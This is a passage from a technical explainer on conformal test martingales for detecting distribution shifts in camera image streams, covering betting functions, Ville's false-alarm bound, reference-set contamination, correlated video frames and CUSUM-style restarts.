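The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by $f(p)$, where $p$ is the image's p-value. When $p$ is uniform, the expected value of $f(p)$ is 1, so the bet is fair. The gambler may use all the earlier p-values to choose the next bet, because they carry no information about the next p-value as long as the distribution hasn't shifted.

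The gambler must bet using the ranks, without seeing the images. Vovk notes that if the gambler could see the images, the only strategy that is fair under every exchangeable distribution would be not to bet. Suppose the first ten frames are all unusually bright for this camera. The eleventh will probably rank as dark, and a gambler who saw the frames and knew the camera could profit from that even without a shift, but the ranks alone don't show that the first ten were unusually bright.

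The simplest bet on strange images is the power bet,

$$f(p)=\varepsilon\,p^{\varepsilon-1},\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1,$$

which integrates to 1 because $p^{\varepsilon}$ goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying these factors gives the power martingale. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the bet bolder:

| p-value | Factor for $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Factor for $\varepsilon=0.92$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.05 | 2.24 | 1.17 |
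| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, six frames in a row at $p=0.05$ raise the wealth from 1 to 125. With $\varepsilon=0.92$, it takes 30 such frames to pass 100. However, setting $\varepsilon=0.5$ also loses wealth faster on ordinary frames, which delays detection if the shift comes late.

### When to raise the alarm

Let $S_n$ be the wealth after $n$ images, and suppose that the gambler stops as soon as it reaches a threshold $c$, at image $\tau$. Every bet was fair, so if nothing changes, the wealth after $n$ images still averages 1 over all possible streams, including those on which the gambler has already stopped. The stopped streams each contribute at least $c$ to this average and the others contribute at least zero:

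$$1=\mathbb{E}\big[S_{\min(\tau,n)}\big]\;\ge\;c\;\mathbb{P}(\tau\le n).$$

The chance of reaching $c$ within $n$ images is therefore at most $1/c$. This is true for every $n$, so it's also true for an endless stream. This result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. So a monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ has a PFA of at most $\alpha$. With a threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

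CUSUM with the same threshold ($e^h=100$) guarantees only an average run length (ARL) of at least 100 images before a false alarm, or five seconds of video. The martingale's guarantee is much stronger because the martingale never resets.

Running several martingales weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If the monitor uses three and raises an alarm when any one reaches 100, the bound on the probability of a false alarm rises from 1% to 3%.

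### How fast does the wealth grow?

After a shift the p-values are no longer uniform. If their density is $\rho$, the log of the wealth grows by $\int\rho\ln f$ per image on average. Vovk shows that the best choice of $f$ is $\rho$ itself, a rule known as Kelly betting. The growth rate is then the KL divergence of $\rho$ from the uniform distribution, so the wealth takes about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\mathrm{KL}$ images to grow from 1 to the threshold.

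The failing lens produces 10% dark frames before the shift and 50% after it. After a long ordinary stretch, the dark frames have p-values spread evenly below 0.1, and the light frames have p-values spread evenly above it. The p-value density after the shift is therefore 5 below 0.1 and 5/9 above it. Exact CUSUM uses the same factors, so ranking does not slow detection here, but not knowing $\rho$ does. The next table gives the approximate number of frames the wealth takes to grow from 1 to 100, for this failure and for a milder one.

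| Share of dark frames | Best possible bet | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=0.92$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 9 | 14 | 59 |
| 10% to 20% | 104 | wealth shrinks | 270 |

The bold bet is four times as fast as the cautious one on the large shift, but it loses about 6% of its wealth per frame on the mild shift. The logarithm of the bold bet's wealth grows only if $-\ln p$ averages more than 1.39. That average is 1 on ordinary frames, and the mild shift raises it only to 1.26. For the cautious bet, the threshold is 1.04.

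The delays for the power bets come from a formula in Ho and Wechsler (2005), *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream by Testing Exchangeability*. They treat the power martingale as an approximation to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which multiplies likelihood ratios until the product crosses a boundary, and borrow Wald's expression for the average sample size:

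$$\mathbb{E}[\text{delay}]\approx\frac{(1-\beta)\,\ln c}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}\big[\ln(\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1})\big]},$$

where $\beta$ is the chance of missing the shift, taken as zero in the table. The connection to Wald's test is closer than they make it sound, because $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$ is exactly the likelihood ratio between p-values with that density and uniform ones. The formula assumes that the p-values keep the same distribution after the shift. In practice the changed images gradually join the comparison group, and the growth slows down.

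Ho and Wechsler also state that a lower $\varepsilon$ lengthens the delay and that a higher one makes the test more sensitive but more prone to false alarms. The lens example is consistent with this for the mild shift but not for the large one. Ville's bound on false alarms is the same for every $\varepsilon$.

### Bets that need no guess

One way to avoid choosing $\varepsilon$ is to divide the starting wealth evenly among all its possible values and let each share grow or shrink separately. The total is

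$$M_n=\int_0^1\prod_{i=1}^n \varepsilon\,p_i^{\varepsilon-1}\,d\varepsilon ,$$

which is again a test martingale, because a collection of fair bets is fair. After six frames at $p=0.05$ it stands at about 76, and the seventh takes it to 172. Compared with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the mixture needs one more frame to pass 100.

A mixture of power bets still assumes that a shift produces small p-values. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012) dropped that assumption in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*. They estimate the density of the p-values seen so far and use the estimate as the next betting function. They prove that if the p-values settle into any stable pattern and the estimate converges to it, the wealth eventually grows at least as fast as with any fixed betting function.

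Vovk gives a version that is easy to work by hand. It divides the interval into $B$ equal bins and puts $C$ imaginary p-values into each, to keep early bets cautious. After $m$ real p-values, of which $m_j$ fell into bin $j$, a new one in that bin multiplies the wealth by

$$\frac{C+m_j}{C+m/B}.$$

If $B=C=10$ and the first 100 p-values are spread evenly, ten to a bin, all the factors are 1 and the gambler isn't betting. If every later p-value falls between 0.4 and 0.5, the factor for that bin rises to 1.43 after ten of them, and a wealth of 1 grows past 100 on the seventeenth. A power bet with $\varepsilon=0.5$ would have lost money on all seventeen.

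Another adaptive bet, the Simple Jumper, is less flexible. In Vovk and colleagues' version, the gambler keeps three pots of money. One bets on small p-values with the factor $1-(p-0.5)$, one bets on large p-values with $1+(p-0.5)$, and one doesn't bet. Before each observation, the gambler takes 1% from each pot and divides the sum equally among the three, so no pot ever empties and the gambler can change direction. No pot can grow by more than half on a single image, so the wealth needs at least 12 images to pass 100, however strange the images are.

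### Which shifts does a bet miss?

A power bet loses wealth when the new images look more ordinary than the old ones. Fedorova and colleagues describe a stream of noisy shapes in which the noise decreases over time, so the p-values cluster near 1. Wealth could also fall when a camera is in fog, because an autoencoder may reconstruct a smooth grey frame with less error than a sharp street scene.

P-values that cluster near the middle are even harder to detect. A camera that freezes on a typical frame keeps producing the same middling score, so at first its p-values all lie near 0.5. The power bet with $\varepsilon=0.5$ loses 29% of its wealth on each of those frames. The Simple Jumper neither gains nor loses, because all three of its pots have a factor of exactly 1 at $p=0.5$. Hallberg Szabadváry explains more generally that the Jumper bets on the mean of the p-values and may miss changes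 in their spread or skewness.

The remedy in that paper is to replace the straight-line bets with polynomials. For example,

$$f(p)=1-\tfrac12\,(6p^2-6p+1)$$

pays 1.25 in the middle of the interval and 0.5 at both ends. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives a bet on p-values that collect at the two ends. A gambler who uses both, along with straight-line bets, covers many more shifts but spreads the starting wealth more thinly.

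Fedorova and colleagues found a case of this kind in real images. They ran the mixture of power bets and their own adaptive bet on 6,435 three-by-three-pixel satellite images in their original order. After the first 1,000 images, the mixture had shrunk to 0.013 and the adaptive bet had reached $3.74\times10^{15}$. Both used the same p-values, so the difference comes entirely from the betting. When the images were in random order, both ended near 0.01.

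A flexible bet does worse than a simpler one when the simpler one happens to suit the data. On 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, the mixture's final value was $2.0\times10^{10}$ and the adaptive bet's was $3.9\times10^{8}$.

### How does it compare with CUSUM?

*A Martingale Framework for Concept Change Detection in Time-Varying Data Streams* (Ho, 2005) turned the 2003 test into a change detector. Ho arranged 7,291 of the postal digits into four segments, each with a different set of three digits, and used the power martingale with $\varepsilon=0.92$. Each of three classifiers separated one digit from the other two and supplied the scores for its own martingale. The detector raised an alarm when any martingale reached 10. It detected the three changes after 45, 99 and 62 images and raised one false alarm.

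That false alarm is unsurprising, because a threshold of 10 allows each martingale up to a 10% chance of raising one. The chance that at least one of the three does so is therefore at most 30%, and this bound applies afresh each time the monitor restarts. On a simulated stream with 99 changes, raising the threshold from 4 to 100 increased the share of alarms that were correct from 82% to 100%, but also lengthened the delays. Ho's scores also required the correct label of every image, which a deployed monitor seldom has.

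Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, made the method cheaper and ran it against classical CUSUM. "Inductive" means that the monitor scores every observation against a fixed training set, so it never has to recompute old scores. They also gave the log of the wealth the same reset as CUSUM:

$$C_n=\max\big(0,\;C_{n-1}+\ln f(p_n)\big).$$

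With the reset, Ville's bound on the PFA no longer holds. Vovk later proved that a conformal CUSUM with threshold $c$ on the wealth scale has an ARL of at least $c$.

Their data were single Gaussian numbers whose mean rose by one standard deviation after about 100 observations. They set the thresholds so that 5% of streams had a false alarm before the change. One score was a likelihood ratio built for Gaussian data, and the other was the average distance to the seven nearest training observations. Exact CUSUM took 6.1 observations on average to detect the change. The conformal monitors took longer:

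| Betting function | Delay, likelihood-ratio score | Delay, nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1.5 below $p=0.5$, 0.5 above | 14.0 | 33.5 |
| Density learned beforehand from a similar change | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Density of the last 100 p-values | 33.1 | 65.3 |
| Average of all power bets | 132.6 | 193.3 |

The crudest bet did best. The last row averages the power bets afresh at each observation, which gives a single fixed bet that loses money whenever $p$ is above about 0.17. That is probably one reason it was so slow to detect a moderate shift. It differs from the 2003 mixture martingale, in which the shares placed on successful bets grow over time.

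Volkhonskiy and colleagues call the results of their best monitors comparable to those of the optimal methods. That seems generous for a shift of this size, where the delays in the second row are 2.5 and 5.7 times as long as CUSUM's. For a shift of two standard deviations, the same monitors took 5.0 and 6.2 observations, against 2.3 for CUSUM. The likelihood-ratio score also requires knowing that the data are Gaussian and roughly how far the mean will move, so the nearest-neighbour column better represents what an operator with a camera and an archive could expect.

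A CUSUM that was given the data's Gaussian form but had to infer both means took 61.6 observations to detect the change, almost twice as long as the crude bet with the nearest-neighbour score. This was a fairly weak comparison, because the CUSUM assumed that the new mean was most likely to be near the old one and was as likely to be lower as higher. When the change came after about 200 observations instead, the CUSUM's delay fell to 37.8, compared with 31.3 for the conformal monitor.

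## What must hold for the false-alarm guarantee, and do camera frames meet it?

Ville's bound on false alarms holds only while the bets are fair. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists exchangeable images among the conditions for fair bets. Image streams put the guarantee at risk because the monitor reuses a limited set of ordinary images for comparison, and because consecutive camera frames are not exchangeable.

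### When the reference set grows

The original conformal martingale keeps its guarantee, but its evidence weakens after a shift as changed images join the comparison group. Suppose that $N$ ordinary images have arrived, followed by $k$ changed ones. The next changed image looks strange beside the $N$ ordinary images and average beside the $k$ changed ones, so its expected p-value is about

$$0.5-D\,\frac{N}{N+k},$$

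where $D$ is the drop in the average p-value right after the shift.

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) calls this test-time contamination and shows it in a simulation with 100 reference scores, followed by 300 ordinary scores and then 2,000 whose mean is one standard deviation higher. $D$ is 0.26 for that shift. The formula gives an average p-value that falls from 0.5 to 0.24 at the shift, has risen to 0.37 after 400 changed scores, and ends at 0.46. The paper's plotted p-values drift back towards 0.5 in the same way.

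Contamination can prevent detection as well as delay it. For modest shifts, the evidence per image is proportional to the square of the deviation from 0.5, so contamination multiplies the evidence from the $k$th changed image by about $(N/(N+k))^2$. These factors sum to about $N$ over all $k$, so an endless stream of changed images gives only about as much evidence as the first $N$ would have given without contamination. With 20 ordinary images and a shift of half a standard deviation, which would give 0.125 per image without contamination, the total is about 2.5. Even a gambler who bets perfectly would typically reach a wealth of only $e^{2.5}\approx12$, and a PFA of 5% requires 20.

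*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports simulations of this kind, with 50 martingales on streams whose class proportions changed early. The change lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%, yet only a small fraction of the martingales detected it, even when some unshifted data came first. If the shift comes before the first image, a martingale without a separate reference set cannot detect it, because the changed images are exchangeable with one another.

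### When the reference set stays fixed

A fixed reference set cannot become contaminated, but all the p-values share its sampling error. With four reference scores, for example, the first ordinary image exceeds all four with probability 1/5, because each of the five scores is equally likely to be the highest. If the ranks were independent, three images in a row would exceed all four with probability 1/125. The true probability is 1/35, because an image that exceeds all four suggests that the reference scores happened to be low, which makes the next image more likely to exceed them too.

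An adaptive gambler profits from this error even if nothing shifts. With $n$ reference images, the average p-value of ordinary images is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{12n}$, or 0.029 for $n=100$. The best bet on such an offset gains about $1/(2n)$ in log wealth per image. Collecting more reference images therefore delays the false alarm but doesn't prevent it. At 20 frames a second, the wealth would pass 100 after roughly 46 seconds (920 frames) with 100 reference images, and after about 16 minutes with 2,040. Both figures ignore the time needed to learn the offset.

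Fixed bets can also break the false-alarm guarantee. The power bet with $\varepsilon=0.92$ loses an average of 0.0034 in log wealth per ordinary image, but sampling error in a reference set of $n$ images shifts that average up or down by about $0.08/\sqrt n$. For 100 reference images the shift is 0.008, more than twice the average loss. By this rough calculation, about a third of such reference sets would make the wealth grow forever on ordinary images, so no threshold could bring the PFA below about one third. With 2,040 reference images, the share is about 3%. The bolder bet with $\varepsilon=0.5$ loses 0.19 per image, so sampling error is much less likely to turn its average loss into a gain.

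Shaer and colleagues simulated an adaptive bettor that treats p-values computed from a fixed reference set as independent. Its false-alarm rate exceeded the 5% target even with large reference sets.

### Taxing every bet

Their remedy is to charge the gambler for the uncertainty. Let $u$ be the share of reference scores at or below the new score, so that a strange image has a $u$ near 1, and let $F$ be the share that an unlimited reference set would give. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $u$ and $F$ differ by no more than

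$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at every possible score simultaneously. The gambler picks a stake $\eta$ before seeing the image, positive to bet on high scores and negative to bet on low ones. The wealth is then multiplied by

$$1+\kappa\Big(\eta\,(u-\tfrac12)-|\eta|\,\epsilon\Big),\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{\tfrac12+\epsilon}.$$

Liu and colleagues compare the second term to a tax, since the gambler pays it whatever the outcome. The quantity $u-\tfrac12$ is the sum of $(u-F)$ and $(F-\tfrac12)$. Without a shift, $F-\tfrac12$ averages zero, and the sampling error $u-F$ can earn the gambler at most $|\eta|\epsilon$, which is exactly the amount of the tax. The wealth therefore cannot grow on average, so Ville's inequality applies again.

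At 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is 0.136 for 100 reference images and 0.043 for 1,000. With a stake of 0.5, an image stranger than 80% of the reference set multiplies the wealth by 1.13 with 100 reference images and by 1.24 with 1,000. If the image is stranger than only 60%, the wealth shrinks by a factor of 0.97 with 100 reference images but grows by a factor of 1.05 with 1,000.

After a shift, the wealth grows steadily only if the average of $u$ differs from 0.5 by more than $\epsilon$. The next table shows the smallest rise in the mean of a Gaussian score that meets this condition, and so can be detected, with a typical reference set.

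| Reference images | $\epsilon$ | Smallest detectable shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.304 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.15 |
| 2,040 | 0.030 | 0.11 |

If the failing lens raises the share of dark frames from 10% to 50%, the average of $u$ rises to 0.70 (with random tie-breaking), well outside both bands. If the share rises only to 20%, the average rises to 0.55. With a reference set of 100 images, that is inside the band, so the shift is hidden. With 1,000 images, it is outside the band by only 0.007.

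A small margin is nearly as bad as none. Shaer and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects any fixed shift whose margin is positive, with an expected delay of order

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the margin is 0.095 with 1,000 reference images and 0.002 with 100.

On real images, the taxed bet needed a few hundred reference images to be worthwhile. Shaer and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts) to ImageNet photographs. They used the entropy of a fixed classifier's output as the score, and each stream had up to 37,500 corrupted images. With 500 or 4,000 reference images, the taxed bet detected the corruptions sooner than a martingale with a growing reference set. With 100, it was no faster,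 and some runs with digital corruptions ended without an alarm.

### How much does the conditional guarantee promise?

The PFA is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$ only when the band contains $F$, which it fails to do for up to a fraction $\delta$ of reference sets. An operator cannot tell whether their reference set is one of these. Averaged over reference sets, the PFA is at most $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\delta$. Shaer and colleagues' synthetic experiments used an $\alpha$ of 5% and a $\delta$ of 10%, so the overall bound was 14.5%.

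Setting $\delta$ to 2.5% and raising the alarm threshold from 20 to 39 brings the overall figure down to 5%. This widens the band for 1,000 images only slightly, from 0.043 to 0.047.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, by Kuang and Xia, proves that the overall false-alarm rate can exceed the nominal one. With five reference scores, $\delta=0.9$ and a target of 1%, the rate is at least 1.2%. Those settings are impractical, and in simulations with Gaussian scores, the conditional method's false-alarm rate stayed below its 5% target at every reference size from 10 to 5,000.

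In their second case, which matters more, they ran the released code on scores that were 0 or 1 with equal probability, with 1,000 reference scores and no shift, and it raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. This happens because of ties. A score of 1 is at least as large as every reference score, so $u=1$, while a score of 0 ties with about half of them, so $u\approx0.5$. The average $u$ is therefore 0.75 instead of 0.5, far outside the band. The dark-or-light score of the failing lens would have the same problem, with an average $u$ of 0.91 on ordinary frames. Shaer and colleagues state their guarantee for any distribution, but their proof needs $F$ to be uniform, which is true only of continuous scores. Breaking ties at random, in both the reference set and the stream, fixes the problem.

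### Using the exact odds of the next rank

Kuang and Xia's own method does without a band. They noticed that the dependence between fixed-reference ranks has a simple exact form. The $n$ reference scores create $n+1$ gaps. If $N_j$ of the first $t-1$ stream images landed in gap $j$, then without a shift the next one lands there with probability

$$\pi_j=\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}.$$

In the example with four reference scores, the probability that the next image's score lands in the top gap is 1/5 at first, 2/6 after one image has landed there, and 3/7 after two. Multiplying the three gives the 1/35 from before.

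The gambler can now bet at fair odds by spreading the wealth over the gaps in proportions $q_j$ before each image. The wealth is then multiplied by $q_j/\pi_j$ for the gap where the image lands. For example, putting 40% on a gap that has a 20% chance doubles the wealth if the image lands there. Without a shift, these factors average exactly 1, so their product is a test martingale, which Kuang and Xia call a predictive rank martingale (PRM). Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ keeps the PFA at or below $\alpha$ for every score distribution and every reference size. This guarantee holds on average over reference sets, rather than for each good reference set.

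The gambler chooses $q$. The "order" version bets that scores have moved up or down and learns the direction and stake from past ranks. The "dispersion" version bets on whether scores collect in the tails or near the middle of the reference distribution. When the standard deviation of a Gaussian score rose from 1 to 1.5 with no change in the mean, the order version and the conditional method detected almost nothing within 1,000 scores, while the dispersion version detected nearly every case. Splitting the starting wealth equally between the two versions yields at least half the wealth of the better one alone.

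The difference from the taxed bet is very large on small reference sets. Kuang and Xia used the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small corrupted images, with a classifier's entropy as the score. The table shows how many corrupted images were needed to detect the shift in 80% of the 150 test streams.

| Reference images | PRM, order version | Growing reference set | Conditional method |
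|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The band explains most of the last column. It is 0.30 for 20 images and 0.19 for 50, while the average of $u$ can be at most 0.5 from the middle. Shaer and colleagues advise against using their method at these sample sizes. With 1,000 Gaussian reference scores and an immediate shift of one standard deviation, the order version reached 80% detection after 24 scores and the conditional method after 30. Across the nine Gaussian settings tested, the order version needed 10% to 23% fewer scores. Kuang and Xia do not compare the methods on image data with more than 50 reference images.

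The growing-reference method took 37 scores in that Gaussian test, more likely because its bets were small than because changed scores contaminated the reference set. Contamination had reduced the deviation by less than 4% after 37 changed scores. In the version tested, the method can gain at most 25% per score, so it needs at least 14 scores to reach a wealth of 20. The conditional method can gain up to about 43% per score and the PRM up to 50%. If the ImageNet-C comparison used the same limits, they also explain some of the conditional method's lead there.

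### What a finite reference set can never show

Contamination also affects the PRM, but through the counts $N_j$ rather than the ranks. Changed images enter these counts and lower the payoff on the gaps where they land. When the shift is present from the start, the expected payoff at image $t$ shrinks in proportion to $(n+1)/(n+t)$, nearly the same factor as for a growing reference set.

No cleverer bet can avoid this. Imagine two situations in which the stream is identical and consists entirely of changed images. In the first, the reference images come from the old distribution. In the second, they come from the new one too, so nothing has shifted and the monitor must stay quiet with probability $1-\alpha$. Only the $n$ reference images differ between the two, so however long the stream, the monitor can tell the situations apart no better than those $n$ images allow. For a Gaussian score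 whose mean moves by $\mu$ standard deviations, Kuang and Xia show that the chance of ever detecting the shift is at most

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt n\,|\mu|-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. At $\alpha=5\%$ and a shift of 0.1, this ceiling is 26% with 100 reference images and 94% with 1,000. For a shift of 0.25, 100 images already allow 80%. The taxed bet would typically miss all three.

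Kuang and Xia prove that if a monitor has a PFA of at most $\alpha$ for every reference set and every distribution, it detects any shift with probability at most $\alpha$, which makes it useless. Any reference set could, by chance, have come from a distribution that nearly always produces the "changed" images. An alarm on those images would then be false, so the monitor must rarely raise one. The conditional method avoids this only by allowing the guarantee to fail for a fraction $\delta$ of reference sets.

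### Frames that resemble each other

Both 2026 methods assume that the images are independent, so their false-alarm guarantees don't cover video. Suppose that a harmless billboard stays in view for six frames, or 0.3 seconds, and each frame has a p-value of 0.05. The power martingale with $\varepsilon=0.5$ goes from 1 to 125 and passes the threshold of 100. Six p-values that small would occur about once in 64 million tries if the frames were independent, but on video every such billboard produces them.

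Suppose a drive consists of unrelated six-frame scenes, and the p-value stays constant within each scene. The first scene alone then raises a false alarm with probability 5.4%, although the threshold is supposed to hold the PFA to 1% on an endless stream. With CUSUM's reset, false alarms would come at least once every six seconds on average. The cautious bet with $\varepsilon=0.92$ is less affected, since the billboard multiplies its wealth by only 2.6, but its bets are no longer fair either, because its average wealth grows by 17% over a six-frame scene.

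With a fixed bet, correlation makes the wealth swing more widely, but the wealth still declines in the long run because its growth rate depends only on how often each p-value occurs. A higher threshold can compensate for the wider swings. But a gambler who keeps adapting to recent frames can predict the next p-value from the last few, so the wealth may grow without limit on a stream that never shifts, and no threshold would then prevent a false alarm.

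*Conformal testing* (2022) illustrates the size of the effect with streams of 10,000 zeros and ones in which each value depends on the one before. One statistic designed to detect this dependence reached about $10^{90}$ in the harder of two cases and $10^{1660}$ in the easier one.

Shaer and colleagues have an example closer to video. They fed their monitor a score equal to 0.7 times its previous value plus fresh noise, a process whose distribution never changes over time. The conditional method raised the alarm sooner than two other methods, one of which uses a growing reference set, and the paper presents this as a success. The score's standard deviation was 1.4, against 1 in the reference set, but Kuang and Xia found that the conditional method barely detects a change in spread alone, so the alarms must have come mostly from the correlation between successive scores. Such an alarm is correct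 when testing whether scores are independent draws from the reference distribution, but it is a false alarm for somebody watching a road camera.

### Can a monitor on video get its guarantee back?

The simplest remedy is to thin the stream by keeping, say, every ninth frame. In Shaer and colleagues' process, the correlation between scores nine steps apart is 0.04, so little dependence would remain. But thinning makes the delay nine times longer. For the large lens failure, the power bet with $\varepsilon=0.5$ needs about 14 frames, which would take 126 frames of video, or 6.3 seconds instead of 0.7. Thinning also gives no guarantee by itself, because frames nine apart can still share the same conditions. A tunnel lasts longer than nine frames, and rain or dusk can last for an hour.

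Treating each scene as one observation restores the guarantee if the scenes are exchangeable. The monitor gives each scene one score, such as the average over its frames, and ranks it against the scores of reference scenes. This makes the reference set smaller. If 2,040 reference frames came in scenes of six, there would be only 340 reference scenes, and the DKW band would widen from 0.030 to 0.074. If frames resemble each other throughout a drive, the whole drive has to count as one observation, so 20 drives give a reference set of 20. At that size, the taxed bet does not work, but a PRM can still detect large shifts.

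A less drastic version keeps the individual frames but updates the wealth only once per scene. The gambler fixes the bet before the scene begins, and afterwards multiplies the wealth by the average of the frames' factors instead of their product. Each factor averages at most 1 on ordinary images, so their average does too, however strongly the frames depend on one another. The billboard multiplies the wealth by 2.24 instead of 125. This method works with the taxed bet if the band allows for correlation among the reference frames, but not with the PRM's odds for single frames, which rely on the frames being independent. Different scenes must still be independent, and the monitor has to decide where each scene ends without using the p-values.

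A monitor can also score a short window of video as one object, so that it detects unusual motion as well as unusual frames. If the reference set has one window from each of many separate drives, the p-value of a single window from a new drive is valid, and an alarm threshold of 0.01 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for that window. The next window from the same drive depends on the first, especially if the two overlap, so the guarantee no longer holds when their factors are multiplied, as with single frames.

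Another approach is to predict each score from the preceding ones and monitor the prediction error. For a score that is 0.7 times its predecessor plus noise, subtracting 0.7 times the previous score leaves only the noise, which is independent from frame to frame. A billboard then causes one large error when it comes into view and another, in the opposite direction, when it leaves. The guarantee depends on how accurate the prediction model is, and real scenes do not follow such a simple rule.

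Prediction errors also make shifts look smaller. If the mean of that score rises by one standard deviation, the first error reflects the whole rise and each later one only 30% of it. The evidence per frame is 0.088, compared with 0.5 for independent frames, so detection takes five to six times as long. This is mainly because correlated frames carry less information, rather than because of a fault in the method. Calculations that assume independent frames therefore underestimate the delay for video.

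The last remedy is to replace Ville's threshold with one set from data. The developer runs the finished monitor on $m$ held-out drives without a shift, records the highest wealth in each, and sets the threshold just above the largest of these values. If a new drive without a shift is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its chance of a false alarm is at most $1/(m+1)$. This bound holds even if frames are correlated or the reference set is unlucky, because both affect the held-out drives and the new one in the same way. With 108 runs without a shift, as many as Cai and Koutsoukos had in their braking experiment, the bound would be 0.9% per run. It applies to the average over possible sets of held-out runs, so the rate for a particular set could be higher.

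The operator gets a false-alarm rate per drive, for drives of the same kind and length, with the monitor restarted for each drive. A fleet that makes 1,000 such drives a day could still expect up to nine false alarms a day. Reducing that to one would take about 1,000 held-out drives. A fixed roadside camera has no separate drives to hold out, because its stream never ends.

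## Why do martingales react late after a long quiet period, and what shortens the delay?

A conformal test martingale slowly loses wealth while nothing changes, and after a shift it must recover those losses before it can raise an alarm. The power bet with $\varepsilon=0.5$ multiplies the wealth by $0.5/\sqrt p$ for a frame with p-value $p$. On quiet frames, the logarithm of this factor averages $\ln 0.5+0.5=-0.193$, so after 1,000 of them (50 seconds of video) the log-wealth is typically near −193. Suppose every frame after the shift has a p-value of 0.05. Each one adds 0.805 to the log-wealth, so the wealth takes 240 frames to return to 1 and six more to pass a threshold of 100. If the shift had come at the first frame, six frames would have been enough. After a quiet hour, the same shift takes about 17,300 frames to detect, or more than 14 minutes.

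Even though the bet is fair, wealth shrinks towards zero on nearly every quiet stream. The average over all possible quiet streams stays at 1 because wealth grows very large on a few of them. The decline is unavoidable because each bet multiplies wealth by a factor that averages 1, and by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of such a factor averages less than zero unless the factor is always exactly 1.

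A martingale reacts late even when the size of the shift is known in advance. For Gaussian scores whose mean rises by $\mu$ standard deviations, the best possible bet raises the martingale's logarithm by an average of $\mu^2/2$ per frame after the shift, but lowers it by the same amount per frame before the shift, so the delay is about as long as the quiet period.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that delays can grow in proportion to $T$, the number of images before the change. In their example, scores are uniform between 0 and 1 before the change and lean towards 1 afterwards, with density proportional to $e^x$. A gambler using the bet that suits this change exactly loses an average of 0.041 in log wealth per image before the change and can gain at most 0.459 per image afterwards, so the delay must be at least about 9% of $T$.

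That 9% assumes that every changed image ranks at the top. The average gain is only 0.041 at first, and it falls as changed images join the comparison group. After roughly $T$ changed images, the bet has recovered little more than a third of the earlier loss and starts losing again. A typical stream with a late change would therefore never trigger an alarm.

More cautious bets lose less during a quiet period. With $\varepsilon=0.92$, 1,000 quiet frames reduce log-wealth by only 3.4, which takes 22 extra frames at $p=0.05$ to recover. The mixture of all power bets does better over long periods because it keeps some of its wealth in bets so cautious that they lose almost nothing. It needs about 65 frames to pass 100 after 1,000 quiet frames, and about 590 after a quiet hour. In an appendix, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that a mixture with enough wealth in suitable cautious bets has a delay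 of at most roughly $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. The linear delays therefore apply to martingales that always bet boldly, not to all martingales.

### Restarting the count

CUSUM avoids the problem by resetting to zero, and the same idea works for the gambler's wealth. Conformal CUSUM raises an alarm when the wealth $S_n$ has grown by a factor of $c$ since some earlier moment, however small it was at that moment. The conformal Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth since every earlier moment:

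$$\max_{i<n}\frac{S_n}{S_i}\ge c \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{i<n}\frac{S_n}{S_i}\ge c.$$

Each ratio is the wealth of a gambler who started with 1 after image $i$. While nothing changes, the sum therefore grows by one per image on average, like its likelihood-ratio counterpart, and both procedures have an ARL of at least $c$. For a target of one false alarm a day, $\ln c$ is 14.4. If every p-value is 0.05, the log wealth from the bet with $\varepsilon=0.5$ reaches this level in 18 frames, regardless of how long the quiet period lasted.

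In their 2021 wine study, Vovk, Petej and colleagues proposed both procedures for deciding when a model needs retraining. They also observed that the plain martingale becomes less efficient the longer it runs.

An operator will usually let the monitor continue after an alarm. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024) show in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* that if the procedure restarts after each alarm, the expected gap between false alarms is at least $c$ images, and in the long run the share of images that raise a false alarm is at most $1/c$. They call these bounds very conservative for CUSUM, because they also hold for the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which raises many more alarms.

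Their main result offers a way to set a less wasteful threshold. Suppose that the designer has a particular change in mind, such as a Gaussian score whose mean rises by $\mu$. The matching bet is

$$f(p)=\exp\!\Big(\mu\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)-\frac{\mu^2}{2}\Big),$$

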